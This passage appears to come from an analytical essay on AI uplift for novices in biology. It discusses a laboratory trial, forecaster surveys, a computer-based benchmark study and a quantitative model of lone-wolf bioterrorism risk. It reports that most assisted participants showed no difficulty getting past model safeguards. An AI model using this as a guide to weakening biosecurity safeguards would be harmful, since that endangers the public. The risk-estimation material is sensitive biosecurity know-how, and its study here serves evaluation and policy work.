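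The researchers pooled the results from all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95 per cent credible interval). The model gives about an 85 per cent chance that AI helps at all.

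This estimate deserves less weight than the main result because it is post-hoc: the researchers chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished. Applying the ratio once for each of the three core tasks would suggest that AI nearly trebles the chance of completing all three, but only if the tasks are independent and the ratio is the same for each. For the core sequence, the same model gives a ratio of only 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, so a modest benefit is the best guess and no benefit remains quite possible.

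### Who came closest

The institute surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Parry and colleagues report the following median predictions for the share of each group that would complete the core tasks.

| Forecasters | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| All 77 | 12% | 27% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 30 biosecurity experts | between 8% and 30% | between 16% and 40% |
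| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

All three groups overestimated how well the novices would do, especially the novices with AI. The 27 per cent forecast implied that about 21 people in the AI group would finish, but four did. The trial's designers had been even more optimistic than the median forecaster, although they had run pilots. Hong and colleagues connect these errors with DellaVigna and Vivalt's finding that forecasters of social science experiments tend to overestimate effects.

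The order of the groups is less certain than it looks in the table. Parry and colleagues checked it with a bootstrap, drawing many random samples from the respondents to see how much the results varied. The superforecasters had the lowest medians and the virologists the highest in more than 75 per cent of the samples. They call this robust, but the order may have differed in up to a quarter of the samples. None of their four direct comparisons between groups reached the usual standard of statistical significance. The closest compared the virologists' 40 per cent for the AI group with everyone else's 20 per cent, with a p-value of 0.065.

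Even if the order is real, it may not reflect skill. When everyone guesses too high, the lowest guesses come closest, so people who habitually give low numbers would look well informed. Virologists may also have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. The Forecasting Research Institute scored 12 questions about the trial, and the 15 most accurate respondents were ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. But all 12 questions concerned one experiment, so one mistaken idea about novices could have made many of the answers wrong. In the 2022 tournament, where the questions covered many subjects, the institute found superforecasters and specialists about equally accurate.

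The ranking also changes when the forecasts are compared on how much AI would multiply the novices' chances. The virologists' two medians imply a ratio of 1.33, almost exactly the 1.32 that Hong and colleagues estimated for the core tasks with their pooled model. The superforecasters' medians imply a ratio of about 2, and the whole panel's imply 2.25. These ratios are rough because the ratio of two medians need not match the ratio a typical forecaster had in mind. All three fall within the trial's wide confidence interval. The forecasters were clearly wrong about how many novices would succeed with AI, but the trial was too small to show that they were wrong about AI's proportional effect.

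### Stated and actual updates

Before they knew the result, the forecasters also estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or cause a trillion dollars of damage. The median was 0.3 per cent. Of the 77 forecasters, 65 answered again after learning the result. Of these 65, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and 9 raised them, and the group's median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent.

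So most of those who changed their estimates lowered them, as one would expect after reassuring news. The size of the fall is harder to judge. In a footnote, Parry and colleagues attribute the 0.2 per cent figure in one of their charts to the full sample of 77, but elsewhere they give that sample's median as 0.3 per cent. The discrepancy is as large as the change they report.

A small update could be reasonable. The outbreak question covers accidental leaks as well as deliberate attacks, and a trial of novices is weak evidence about accidents in professional laboratories. The question also concerns 2028, when AI models will be more capable than those of mid-2025. The forecasters lowered their estimates of what novices could do much more than their outbreak forecasts, as one would expect if they thought novices accounted for only part of the risk.

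Part of the fall may also have nothing to do with AI. The panel had expected 12 per cent of the internet group to succeed, but only 6.6 per cent did. Someone who concluded that beginners are less capable than they had thought would lower their risk estimate even if AI made no difference to the risk.

Puzzlingly, the 15 most accurate forecasters seem to have reacted to the result about as much as everyone else, although it should have surprised them least. Forecasters who had expected a low success rate learned less from the trial than those who had expected a high one, and should on average have changed their estimates less. Six of the 15 lowered their estimates, eight kept them and one raised theirs. Subtracting these from the totals shows that 20 of the other 50 also lowered theirs, which is the same share of 40 per cent. The accurate group's median fell from 0.18 to 0.10 per cent, proportionally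 at least as large a fall as the whole sample's. Perhaps even the accurate forecasters had expected somewhat more of the novices, and 15 people are too few for a firm conclusion.

These figures don't show whether people changed their estimates as they had said they would. Testing that requires comparing each person's advance forecast for a result like the real one with that person's later estimate. Active Site had wanted the forecasters to record beforehand how different results would change their views of the risk, so the institute may well have the necessary answers, but Parry and colleagues published only medians and counts.

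The counts do not show whether forecasters updated as they had said they would. Suppose two forecasters, Omar and Petra, both started at 0.4 per cent and stayed there. Omar had said that a success rate near 5 per cent would lower his estimate to 0.2 per cent. Petra had said that such a result would not change hers, because she worries about trained biologists. Only Petra did what she had said, yet both would count among the 30 who left their estimates unchanged. The count of the 26 who lowered their estimates has the same limitation. It would have included Omar if he had moved to 0.3 per cent, although that is only half of his stated update.

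The medians offer one very rough substitute. When the forecasters imagined a future trial in which only 5 per cent succeeded, their median outbreak forecast was 0.3 per cent, the same as the baseline. On that basis, the typical respondent expected no change and then lowered their forecast slightly. But the imagined trial would have taken place in 2026 with newer models, and the medians may come from different people. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the forecasters moved further than they had said they would.

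### Imagined results for 2026

The questions about a future trial are more useful as a record for next time. The forecasters were to suppose that someone repeated the experiment in 2026 with the same design and number of people but newer models.

| Imagined result in 2026 | Median outbreak forecast for 2028 |
|---|---|
| 5% complete the core tasks | 0.3% |
| 25% complete them with AI, 5% without | 0.7% |
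| 50% complete them | 1.3% |

A fivefold rise in success would thus slightly more than double the risk. Suppose that one-third of the 0.3 per cent risk rises in proportion to the success rate of novices with AI, and the rest stays fixed. The forecast would then be 0.7 per cent at a success rate of 25 per cent and 1.2 per cent at a success rate of 50 per cent, very close to the panel's answers. The forecasters probably didn't reason like this, and some may have treated a high success rate as a sign that AI was advancing in other ways too. But their answers are consistent with one another, with increases in risk roughly proportional to increases in success.

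They also rise less steeply than the answers in the earlier survey by Williams and colleagues, where a test score alone raised the median fivefold.

After seeing the 2025 result, the forecasters thought the alarming outcomes were unlikely. Their median predicted success rate for the AI group was 7 per cent in a 2026 trial and 11 per cent in a 2030 trial. A success rate of 25 per cent in 2026 would therefore be what Rosenberg and colleagues call a red flag.

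The forecasters also agreed closely about 2026. The middle half of their predictions lay between 6 and 7.5 per cent, a difference of about one person in a group of 77. Chance alone could easily change the result of a repeat trial by several times that much, so if the forecasters were predicting the observed result, their agreement doesn't mean that any of them could predict it so precisely. They had just learned that the 2025 figures were 5.2 and 6.6 per cent, and many seem to have added a little to those numbers.

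That may be wise, but it implies that a year of progress in AI would hardly help novices, and earlier panels had repeatedly underestimated progress on written tests. By May 2026 the latest models were scoring between 55 and 61 per cent on the VCT, according to the Hindustan Times, compared with 43.8 per cent for o3 a year earlier. If a repeat of the trial found a success rate of 25 per cent, these forecasters, who overestimated AI in 2025, would have underestimated it in 2026.

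### Why the forecasts drew together

The middle half of the outbreak forecasts ranged from 0.005 to 1 per cent in the first survey and covered a notably narrower range in the second. Parry and colleagues attribute this to the forecasters' having seen both the trial result and one another's predictions. The narrowing would be encouraging if it showed that tests can help settle disputes about risk, but because the forecasters received both kinds of information together, it is hard to tell how much of it was due to the trial result.

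The trial result is evidence about novices and AI, whereas other people's forecasts are evidence about what those people think. If 77 people who disagree about biology learn each other's numbers and edge towards the middle, the range of their forecasts will shrink without any experiment. Moving towards other people's forecasts can still be sensible, since an average of many forecasts is often better than a single one.

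The direction in which estimates moved could help explain why they moved. Few novices succeeded, which gave people with high estimates a reason to lower them but gave those at 0.005 per cent hardly any reason to raise theirs. If the lowest estimates rose, the likelier cause is that the people who made them saw how far they were from everyone else. This could also be why some of the nine people who raised their forecasts after good news did so.

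Dropout may also have contributed to the narrowing, because 12 of the 77 people did not answer the second survey. If the six with the highest forecasts and the six with the lowest had left, and nobody else had changed their mind, each end of the range covering the middle half of the answers would have moved inwards by three places in the ranking, and the range would have narrowed. But the 12 may not have given extreme forecasts. The institute could check whether dropout had an effect by comparing the remaining 65 people's answers in both surveys.

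Some narrowing might have occurred even if the institute had told the forecasters nothing. Extreme answers caused by carelessness or a misplaced decimal point tend to be less extreme on a second attempt. Everyone could also read the same news during the three months between the surveys.

A slightly different second survey would separate these causes. Before the result is known, each forecaster would give a baseline forecast and a conditional forecast for each of several possible results, specifying the success rate both with and without AI. The organisers would then divide the forecasters by chance into three groups:

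- The first group learns the trial result and answers again, then sees the other forecasts and answers once more.
- The second group sees the other forecasts first and the trial result second, answering after each.
- The third group answers again without learning anything new.

The third group's answers show how much forecasts drift on their own. If the first group's range narrows by more than that before its members see any other forecasts, the trial caused the extra narrowing. If the range narrows only afterwards, the forecasters were mostly moving towards one another. Comparing the first group's answers immediately after the result with their own conditional forecasts would also provide the missing test of whether they changed their estimates as they had said they would.

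All of this has to happen before the result becomes public, and the organisers would need to follow up with every forecaster to get every answer. They would also need more forecasters, because 77 people split into three groups makes about 25 per group, which is enough to notice a large shift in the typical answer but not to measure a range reliably. With only 77, it would be better to drop the third group, or to show everybody the trial result first and the other forecasts in a later round. Either version costs little compared with the trial, which cost 1.9 million dollars and occupied four people for more than a year, according to Righetti's METR post.

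### Whether anyone has repeated the trial

Righetti proposes running trials like this about every six months, partly to check what benchmark scores mean in practice. Four new leading models came out during his trial, and he says adding another model is fairly cheap because most of the cost is fixed. He also found the recorded predictions very useful for interpreting the result.

Active Site has committed to repeating the work. MATS's *Active Site*, a page where a mentor from the non-profit invites applications for a research fellowship, mentions data expected from "a new 2026 novice uplift study". Active Site does not appear to have published a result from that study by December 2026.

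The closest thing to an update is a new analysis of the old trial. In November 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans) described how researchers from SecureBio and the think tank RAND had reviewed the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. They concentrated on a planning step in one core task, which participants did entirely on a computer and which should have suited an AI model well. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the AI group as completing this step. Only 12 of them completed the task, so the main difficulty seemed to be the hands-on lab work. The notebooks were evidence against this, because they showed that only 29 people had used a workable plan in their last attempt. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41 per cent, about twice the rate that the original count implied.

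The true effect of better advice could be smaller, since the participants who arrived at a workable plan may have been more able anyway. But the finding complicates a popular interpretation of the trial. *From Protocol to Pipette*, a commentary from March 2026, compared the trial with a study in which novices with AI were about four times as accurate as others on computer-based biology questions. The commentary concluded that the intellectual obstacles to dangerous biology were falling faster than the physical ones. According to the new analysis, some of the failures in the laboratory were also intellectual, and the models had helped cause them.

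Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions, so a new trial could find a larger benefit. Only a new trial can show whether novices would turn the better advice into finished work. The institute's forecasters have already recorded their prediction of 7 per cent for 2026 and what they would conclude about the risk if the figure were 25 or 50 per cent.

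## Whether the results narrowed the dispute or moved it

By early 2026, people who disagreed about whether AI makes epidemics likelier had a test score, a study of beginners at computers and a laboratory trial to argue about. Whether this evidence narrowed their dispute depends on what counts as narrowing. Three tests seem reasonable:

- The opponents' risk estimates draw closer together.
- People change their estimates by about as much as they had said they would.
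- The objections that people raise after a result were on record before it.

A dispute can pass one of these tests and fail the others. Estimates can converge because people copy one another, which may have happened among the trial's forecasters. Yael and Blake, from the 2023 collaboration, would have ended up further apart after a positive finding even if both had updated exactly as they said they would. Someone who records twenty objections in advance can honestly dismiss almost any result.

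In December 2024, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the published evidence and concluded that the language models of the time posed no immediate risk, partly because an attacker needs much more than information. In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 model matched a strong team of virologists on the VCT. Two studies of beginners followed in February 2026. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that AI helped beginners a great deal with biology problems on a computer. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, beginners with AI completed the core tasks no more often than those without it.

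| Result | What people had said before | What people said after | Question then in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 matches a top team of virologists on the VCT | First expert panel: this would raise the yearly risk from 0.3% to 1.5%. Peppin and colleagues: information is only one part of an attack | A later panel puts the yearly risk at 0.3% | Does a high score mean that a beginner can do more? |
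| Beginners with AI do far better on biology problems at a computer | Peppin and colleagues: studies show no significant benefit over the internet | Zhang and colleagues: whether this carries over to laboratories is an open question | Can beginners turn good answers into laboratory work? |
| In the laboratory, 5.2% succeed with AI and 6.6% without | Later panel: 27% would succeed with AI and 12% without | Later panel lowers its risk estimate from 0.3% to 0.2%. Critics: wrong people, poor use of AI, old models | Would trained people, practised users or newer models do better? |

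### Two panels and the same 0.3 per cent

The first row looks like a failure to update. The panel surveyed by Parry and colleagues answered at least four months after the pass, but still gave the same figure as the starting estimate of the experts surveyed by Williams and colleagues. However, the two panels were made up of different people, so the strength of the comparison depends on how similar they were.

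Both panels forecast the risk for 2028, but the later panel's question also included very costly outbreaks with fewer deaths. A broader event cannot be less likely than a narrower one, so the later panel's figure should be 0.3 per cent or lower under the first panel's definition. The difference in wording therefore makes the lack of an increase slightly harder to explain.

Chance does not explain the difference between the panels either. Half of the first panel's experts said the risk would be 1.5 per cent or more after a pass. If opinion in the field had not changed, about 38 of the later panel's 77 members should have said the same. But three-quarters said 1 per cent or less, so at most about 19 did.

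The later panel's larger share of superforecasters explains little, because superforecasters in the first survey had given similar answers to the experts'. Parry and colleagues do not report whether anyone took part in both surveys, though some overlap is quite possible, since the same institute recruited both panels. Overlap would make the comparison more informative, because anyone who had said they would raise their estimate to 1.5 per cent and then answered 0.3 per cent would have departed from their own forecast. Nobody can tell whether anyone did this unless the institute links individual answers across the two surveys.

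Parry and colleagues also do not report whether the panel's members knew about o3's score. Most of the biosecurity experts had probably heard of it, since TIME had covered the first survey in July. A virologist who did not use language models might easily have missed it.

Forecasters who knew the score might have thought that AI companies had already responded to the danger. The first panel had expected safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for genetic material to remove most of the added risk. Between the two surveys, Anthropic gave its Claude Opus 4 model a stricter safety designation, partly because of the results of its own uplift trials, as Zhang and colleagues mention. A forecaster who trusted such measures could accept the first panel's 1.5 per cent as a forecast for a world without them and still answer 0.3 per cent. That would have been rather optimistic, because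 the screening was not yet compulsory. Zhang and colleagues later reported that 89.6 per cent of their participants with AI showed no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards.

The alarming wording of the VCT question may itself have pushed up the first panel's answers. The later panel's answers hint at this effect. Its median risk estimate was 0.3 per cent when it expected 27 per cent of the novices with AI to succeed, but 0.7 per cent when Parry and colleagues asked it to imagine that 25 per cent succeeded in 2026. If the same people gave all these answers in the first survey, they more than doubled their risk estimate when asked to imagine roughly the success rate they already expected from older models. The published medians don't show whether the same people gave these answers. If the VCT question had the same effect, the first panel's 1.5 per cent was partly a reaction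 to being asked, and its experts would not have reached that estimate just by reading about o3 in the news.

The comparison shows that a risk of 1.5 per cent had not become the usual estimate among the kinds of people the institute surveys, but it can't show that any individual broke a promise. The institute could run a cheap experiment to find out whether people hadn't heard about the VCT results or had heard and discounted them. It would tell a random half of a new panel about the results and then ask everyone for the same risk estimate. A much higher figure from the informed half would suggest that the others hadn't heard. If both halves said 0.3 per cent, people who knew about the pass would evidently think it mattered less than the first panel had said it would.

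### From a test score to laboratory work

A reasonable argument for not reacting to o3's score was on record before the score existed. Peppin and colleagues describe an attack as a chain of steps in which someone forms the intention, settles on an idea, turns it into biological data such as a genome, makes the living organism, tests it and releases it. A language model that supplies information helps mainly with the early steps, and the rest still require equipment, materials and practical skill.

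Their review claimed that language models gave people no meaningful advantage over the internet in planning an attack. Of the four studies they examined, the most alarming had not compared AI with the internet. A RAND study with 45 participants and an OpenAI study with 100 had made the comparison and found no statistically significant benefit. Anthropic had reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model without giving enough detail for others to judge it. The review also claimed that nobody had measured how better information affects the later steps of an attack, so an attack might remain unlikely even if information became easier to get.

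The computer-based study is strong evidence against the first claim, at least for newer models. Zhang and colleagues gave novices problems from eight biology benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy answered the written and multiple-choice questions over two months, switching between using AI and using the internet alone. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, usually did one long task each, with or without AI.

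The study reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate overall as the controls (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is a ratio of odds. Accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent, a factor of roughly three and a half. On the VCT, novices scored 5.1 per cent without AI and 27.7 per cent with it, which was higher than virologists had scored without AI.

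Yet this did not settle the dispute. Only ten people answered most of the benchmarks, and some participants had experience in testing language models or writing prompts for them, which most novices lack. The models also often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help. On one test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49 per cent and the assisted novices 25 per cent. The study therefore partly measured whether people recognised a good answer and copied it down, which would not be enough to do the manual part of laboratory work.

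AI also made no clear difference on one of the eight benchmarks, a long virology design problem for which everybody received the key scientific paper. Novices scored 53 per cent with AI and 58 per cent without it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that, because participants were given the paper, they mainly had to read rather than search for information. If they are right, much of AI's advantage on the other benchmarks may have come from finding information, the step that Peppin and colleagues thought least decisive. But this result is weak evidence, because the organisers had accidentally left out part of the instructions for the problem and the models sometimes refused to help with it.

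Zhang and colleagues call the step from digital tasks to physical laboratories "an urgent open question". The laboratory trial, published in the same month and using largely the same models, provides part of the answer. The pooled analysis by Hong and colleagues suggests that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical laboratory task by 1.42, with an upper limit of 2.62. The computer study's interval, converted from odds to accuracy with a starting point of 5 per cent, is about 2.4 to 5.3. The two ranges barely overlap, so AI probably helped novices more at a computer than in a laboratory, although the people and tasks differed too much for a strict comparison.

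So the review's second claim held up better than its first. But the second claim was easy to defend, because Peppin and colleagues had not said how much AI would have to help in a laboratory to change their minds.

### What the trial left open

Luca Righetti, who helped to run the trial, considers the result mildly reassuring. In his post for METR, he writes that it led several people to lower their risk estimates somewhat, and that the current risk looks lower than most experts had inferred from benchmarks alone. He does not think trials can replace other tests. His trial measured a model's ability combined with its users' ability to make use of it, and nobody knows yet whether such trials overstate or understate what would happen elsewhere. They might understate it because people take time to learn to use AI, and because other developers may need months to build useful tools on top of a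 new model. Hong and colleagues note that the work could have been easier than a real project because the organisers supplied the laboratory and the materials, divided the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them.

Other critics thought the trial had tested the wrong people. Someone with training knows what to ask, notices wrong answers and already has some manual skill, so a model should become useful to that person long before it can help a beginner do the whole job. On this view, a regulator who waits for novices to succeed in a trial will leave trained people with dangerous help for years. Past attacks support the worry. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with scientific degrees, and US investigators blamed the anthrax letters of 2001 on a scientist at an army laboratory.

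One reply to this argument is that novices far outnumber experts. Suppose one person in a million would kill on a huge scale if they could. That would be 300 people among 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 among 200,000 Americans with biology doctorates. Defenders of the original argument answer that the important question is which group AI makes dangerous first, and that an expert's attack would do more harm. Others think AI adds little for experts, who may already know how to do such work. They expect it to help people in between the most, such as someone with an undergraduate degree in biology who is good at using AI.

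The danger AI adds through each group is the group's size multiplied by the increase in its members' chance of success, so size alone doesn't show which group adds more. If AI raised a novice's chance from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000, the 300 novices would account for 0.03 extra successes. If it raised an expert's chance from 10 to 20 per cent, the 0.2 experts would account for 0.02. These chances are invented, and small changes to them would put either group well ahead. The trial provides some evidence about the increase for novices but hardly any about the increase for experts, because all its participants were beginners. Those with slightly more biology experience did not gain noticeably more from AI in cell culture.

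Righetti thinks the novice trial is informative about other threats, since models that score well in one area tend to score well in others. But he accepts that researchers need to study experts too, and wants pilot studies to start now. He expects this work to be harder, because teams of experts are difficult to recruit, success is difficult to define when the research is new, and the research itself could be misused. Experts also differ so much that two groups might not be comparable. Each expert could instead do one task with AI and a similar one without it, as the ten participants in the computer study did. But someone who learns a technique from AI during the first task would still know it during the second.

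Another objection is that the participants used the models badly. They had only four hours' training, and two in five members of the AI group never uploaded an image, although the models can comment on photographs. The computer study makes this plausible, since its novices often did worse than the models alone. But in the trial, people who used the models more, or who uploaded more images, were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. This is weak evidence against the objection, because people who were struggling may have asked for more help, which would hide a benefit. The later review of the notebooks traced some mistakes to the models' advice, so better users would have avoided only some of the failures.

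The models were also old by the time the results came out. Participants got GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended, and the paper appeared the following February. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that the newest models could do. That limit is fair, but developers release models faster than researchers can test them, so setting results aside for this reason alone would rule out nearly every trial of this length.

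Most of these objections were not entirely new. Active Site presented the result as a snapshot of mid-2025. The training session shows that the organisers knew people might use the models badly. OpenAI's 2024 study had tested 50 people with doctorates in biology alongside 50 students, so the question of who benefits was also familiar. But a general worry is less useful than a commitment made in advance, and no critic seems to have published a statement before the trial that a failure among novices would leave their risk estimate unchanged.

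### Fair reservations and moved goalposts

Moving the goalposts means changing what counts as success after seeing the result. The accusation is hard to prove because of what philosophers call the Duhem–Quine problem, after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine. Nobody can test a hypothesis alone, because its predictions also depend on many auxiliary assumptions about the instruments, the conditions and the people involved. If a prediction fails, we can conclude only that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false.

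The prediction that more novices would succeed with AI came from the hypothesis that AI gives useful help in a laboratory. It also depended on the assumptions that participants could get that help from the models, that eight weeks was long enough, and that about 75 people per group were enough to detect the difference. When the prediction failed, someone who believed the hypothesis could blame any of these assumptions without contradicting themselves.

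Probability is more useful than logic here. Before the trial, a hypothetical expert, Irene, thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that AI greatly helps novices in the laboratory. She thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the trial is unsound, meaning it could not reveal such help, perhaps because the participants would use the models badly. She assumes that a sound trial would miss a real effect one time in ten. If there is no effect, or if the trial is unsound, she expects it to show no benefit nine times in ten.

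If the trial shows no benefit, Irene's belief that AI helps should fall from 60 to 30 per cent. Out of 1,000 imagined cases, AI helps and the trial is sound in 480, and 48 of these show no benefit. AI helps but the trial is unsound in 120, and 108 of these show no benefit. AI does not help in 400, and 360 of these show no benefit. The trial therefore shows no benefit in 516 cases, and AI helps in 156 of them. The trial is unsound in 108 of those 156, so if AI does help, the chance that the trial was unsound has risen from 20 to 69 per cent.

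So Irene is right to trust the trial less because its result disappointed her. Her only mistake would be to leave her confidence in her hypothesis unchanged. She could stay at 60 per cent only if she had been certain from the start that the trial would be unsound, and then a large success for the AI group shouldn't have impressed her either. Anyone who objects to a result can usefully ask whether they would have raised the same objection to the opposite result.

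Critics who say that novices are the wrong people to test can partly answer this. Success by novices using AI would have been alarming because trained people could presumably succeed too, while failure by novices is weak evidence about trained people. This reasoning is consistent, but by the averaging rule, a failure can leave the critics' estimates almost unchanged only if they had thought success very unlikely. Most of the forecasters, at least, had expected AI to help novices considerably.

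Irene's calculation needs probabilities that people seldom write down, but the philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a standard that doesn't require them. He thought scientists were entitled to protect the core of a theory by adjusting the auxiliary assumptions around it, provided that the adjusted theory made new predictions and some of them came true. He called a series of adjustments "degenerating" if it only explained away failures.

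When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 they found Neptune. When Mercury strayed too, they proposed a planet called Vulcan, but nobody ever found it, and Einstein's theory of gravity eventually explained Mercury's orbit. Proposing Vulcan was fair because it gave other astronomers a place to look. It would have become cheating if its supporters had moved the planet somewhere less visible after every failed search.

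By this standard, the objection that a test score is not laboratory skill has held up well. It implied that novices would gain less from AI in a laboratory than on written problems, which seems to be true. The objection that participants used the AI poorly implies that people with 40 hours of training would gain more than people with four, and researchers could test this by assigning the training at random. The objection that the studies tested the wrong people implies that trained biologists would gain more from AI than novices do.

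People who object that the models are old imply that newer ones would raise the success rate, and they can say by how much. Parry and colleagues' panel forecast a small increase, to 7 per cent in a 2026 trial. Righetti gives a benefit of 15 percentage points as an example of a result that would be easier to interpret now that people know how rarely novices succeed. Someone who says only that the models have improved, and repeats it after the next disappointing trial, has not made a prediction that a trial could prove wrong.

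### A more specific question, or an endless series of them

There is a good case that the dispute has made progress. The computer-based study made it hard to doubt that a language model gives novices help on difficult biology problems that a search engine does not, though a careful reader of the evidence could still doubt this in 2024. It is also now hard to maintain that a 2025 model which outscored virologists would get many beginners through eight weeks of laboratory work, which was a reasonable view in the spring of that year. Sceptics and worried experts have each lost an argument, and experiments could answer the questions that remain. The 2023 collaboration ended less promisingly, with a disagreement about how far to trust long theoretical arguments.

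The opposing case is that the questions have no natural end. Peppin and colleagues describe a chain of about half a dozen links, and at each one a critic can ask about novices or experts, trained or untrained users, and commercial models or open-weight ones, which people can download and modify to remove the safeguards. The trial covered a few laboratory skills, one kind of user and one generation of models, and it took a team more than a year. New models can make an answer obsolete before anyone has agreed on the next question, so the argument could continue indefinitely even if everybody were honest. Less honest people can exploit this. A developer who doesn't want to pay for safeguards can always ask for one more study, and a campaigner for strict rules can say that every reassuring study measured the wrong thing.

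So far, what people disagree about has changed much more than their estimates. Estimates within the later panel did move closer together, for whatever reason, but its final median of 0.2 per cent is close to the 0.3 per cent that the first panel gave before any of these results existed. Forecasters may still have learned from the results, since a worrying test score and a reassuring trial should partly cancel out. Only individual forecasts taken after each result could show whether someone raised their estimate and then lowered it, or never changed it.

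Conditional forecasts could at least show whether the next study is worth funding. Before anyone pays for a trial with trained biologists, people from both camps could say what risk they would estimate if AI doubled the biologists' success rate and if it made no difference. Suppose a doubling would raise a worried expert's estimate from 2 to 4 per cent and a sceptic's from 0.01 to 0.5 per cent. The worried expert's estimate would then be eight times the sceptic's instead of 200 times, so the trial would have a real chance of narrowing their dispute. If no result would change either estimate, they must disagree about something else, which they should identify before commissioning the trial.

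## Attaching decisions to results before they are known

A trial can settle what to do about a risk even if two people still disagree widely about its size. They only have to agree beforehand which action will follow from each result. For example, a decision-maker doesn't need to know whether the yearly risk is 0.6 or 1 per cent if the same safeguard is worth having at either figure.

### One trigger for two risk estimates

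After the system in the power-plant example scored 60 per cent, Ruth put the yearly risk of a blackout at 0.7 per cent and Tomas put it at 0.2 per cent. Suppose a blackout would cost $10 billion, and the developer could halve the risk with a safeguard costing $20 million a year. The safeguard is worth its price if half the risk, multiplied by $10 billion, is more than $20 million. That is true of any risk above 0.4 per cent, so Ruth wants the safeguard now and Tomas does not.

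They agree on a new test made of unpublished tasks. Both think a system with the critical skill would pass it nine times in ten, and a system without the skill one time in ten. They still put the yearly risk at 1 per cent if the system has the skill and 0.1 per cent if it does not. Bayes' theorem then gives their conditional forecasts.

| | Now | If the system passes | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
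| Ruth's estimate | 0.7% | 0.95% | 0.26% |
| Tomas's estimate | 0.2% | 0.58% | 0.11% |
| Who wants the safeguard | Ruth | Both | Neither |

Ruth and Tomas disagree about the safeguard today but will agree about it after either result, even though Ruth's risk estimate will still be well above Tomas's. Ruth gives the system a 63 per cent chance of passing and Tomas gives it 19 per cent. The bargain is easier to make because each expects the result to support their position.

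The trigger works because the break-even risk of 0.4 per cent lies between each person's two conditional forecasts. They don't have to agree exactly on the costs either. If Tomas thought the safeguard would cost $25 million, his break-even risk would be 0.5 per cent and he would still accept the trigger. But if the safeguard cost $4 million, both would want it whatever the result, and the developer could install the safeguard without running the test. If it cost $80 million, neither would want it even after a pass.

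A trigger also doesn't help people whose estimates would barely change. In the 2023 collaboration, Blake would have put the risk of catastrophe at about 0.2 per cent after either result, and Yael would have put it at 19 per cent or more. If a precaution is worth taking at 19 per cent but not at 0.2, no result of that test could make them agree on whether to take it.

### From a trial result to a yearly risk

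Ruth and Tomas could do this calculation because they already had estimates of the risk with and without the skill. Righetti (2025) tries to estimate these figures for biology in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI. The report covers only attacks by "lone wolves", meaning up to five people acting without the backing of a state or terrorist organisation. It defines an epidemic as an outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people.

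The main scenario has two conditions. In a three-month laboratory trial, AI raises the share of people with a STEM bachelor's degree who can make an influenza virus by 10 percentage points. In a separate study, judges from the national security community rate attack plans written with AI's help 7 out of 9 on average. Teams with only the internet scored 3.5 in earlier research.

The model starts with the number of people who have the money and education to make an attempt. It multiplies this by the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, the share who could also overcome the practical obstacles outside the laboratory, and the share who would try in a given year. Arrows in the table mark figures that change in the AI scenario.

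| | Laboratory biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the means | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Could also overcome practical obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million capable people | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

(Righetti's tables label the third row as the share who would be caught or stopped, but the totals come out roughly right only if it is the share who would get through.)

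Before AI, the first three rows give about 20,000 capable PhDs, 52,000 capable graduates and 52,000 others. Multiplying each group by its rate of attempts and adding the results gives a 0.8 per cent chance of an attack in a given year. The fifth input is the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, which Righetti puts at one in five, so the yearly risk of an epidemic is about 0.16 per cent. The same calculation for the AI scenario gives about 1.1 per cent. Righetti also gave every input a range and ran 100,000 simulations, which produced medians of 0.15 per cent before AI and 1.05 per cent with it. The uncertainty is very large, with a 90 per cent interval for the AI scenario of 0.15 to 12.75 per cent.

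The laboratory trial in the scenario would measure only one of the figures that change, the rise from 1 to 11 per cent among STEM graduates. Changing that figure alone raises the hand-calculated risk from 0.16 to about 0.47 per cent. Righetti also assumes that AI this useful would double the success rate of PhDs and raise that of other people tenfold, which brings the risk to about 0.7 per cent. The rest of the increase comes from his assumption that twice as many people without PhDs would try because the work is easier. These assumptions are plausible, but a sceptic could accept the trial result and reject all of them. The condition about attack plans changes no figure, because Righetti assumes that the better plans would roughly make up for the lower ability of the people newly able to make a virus.

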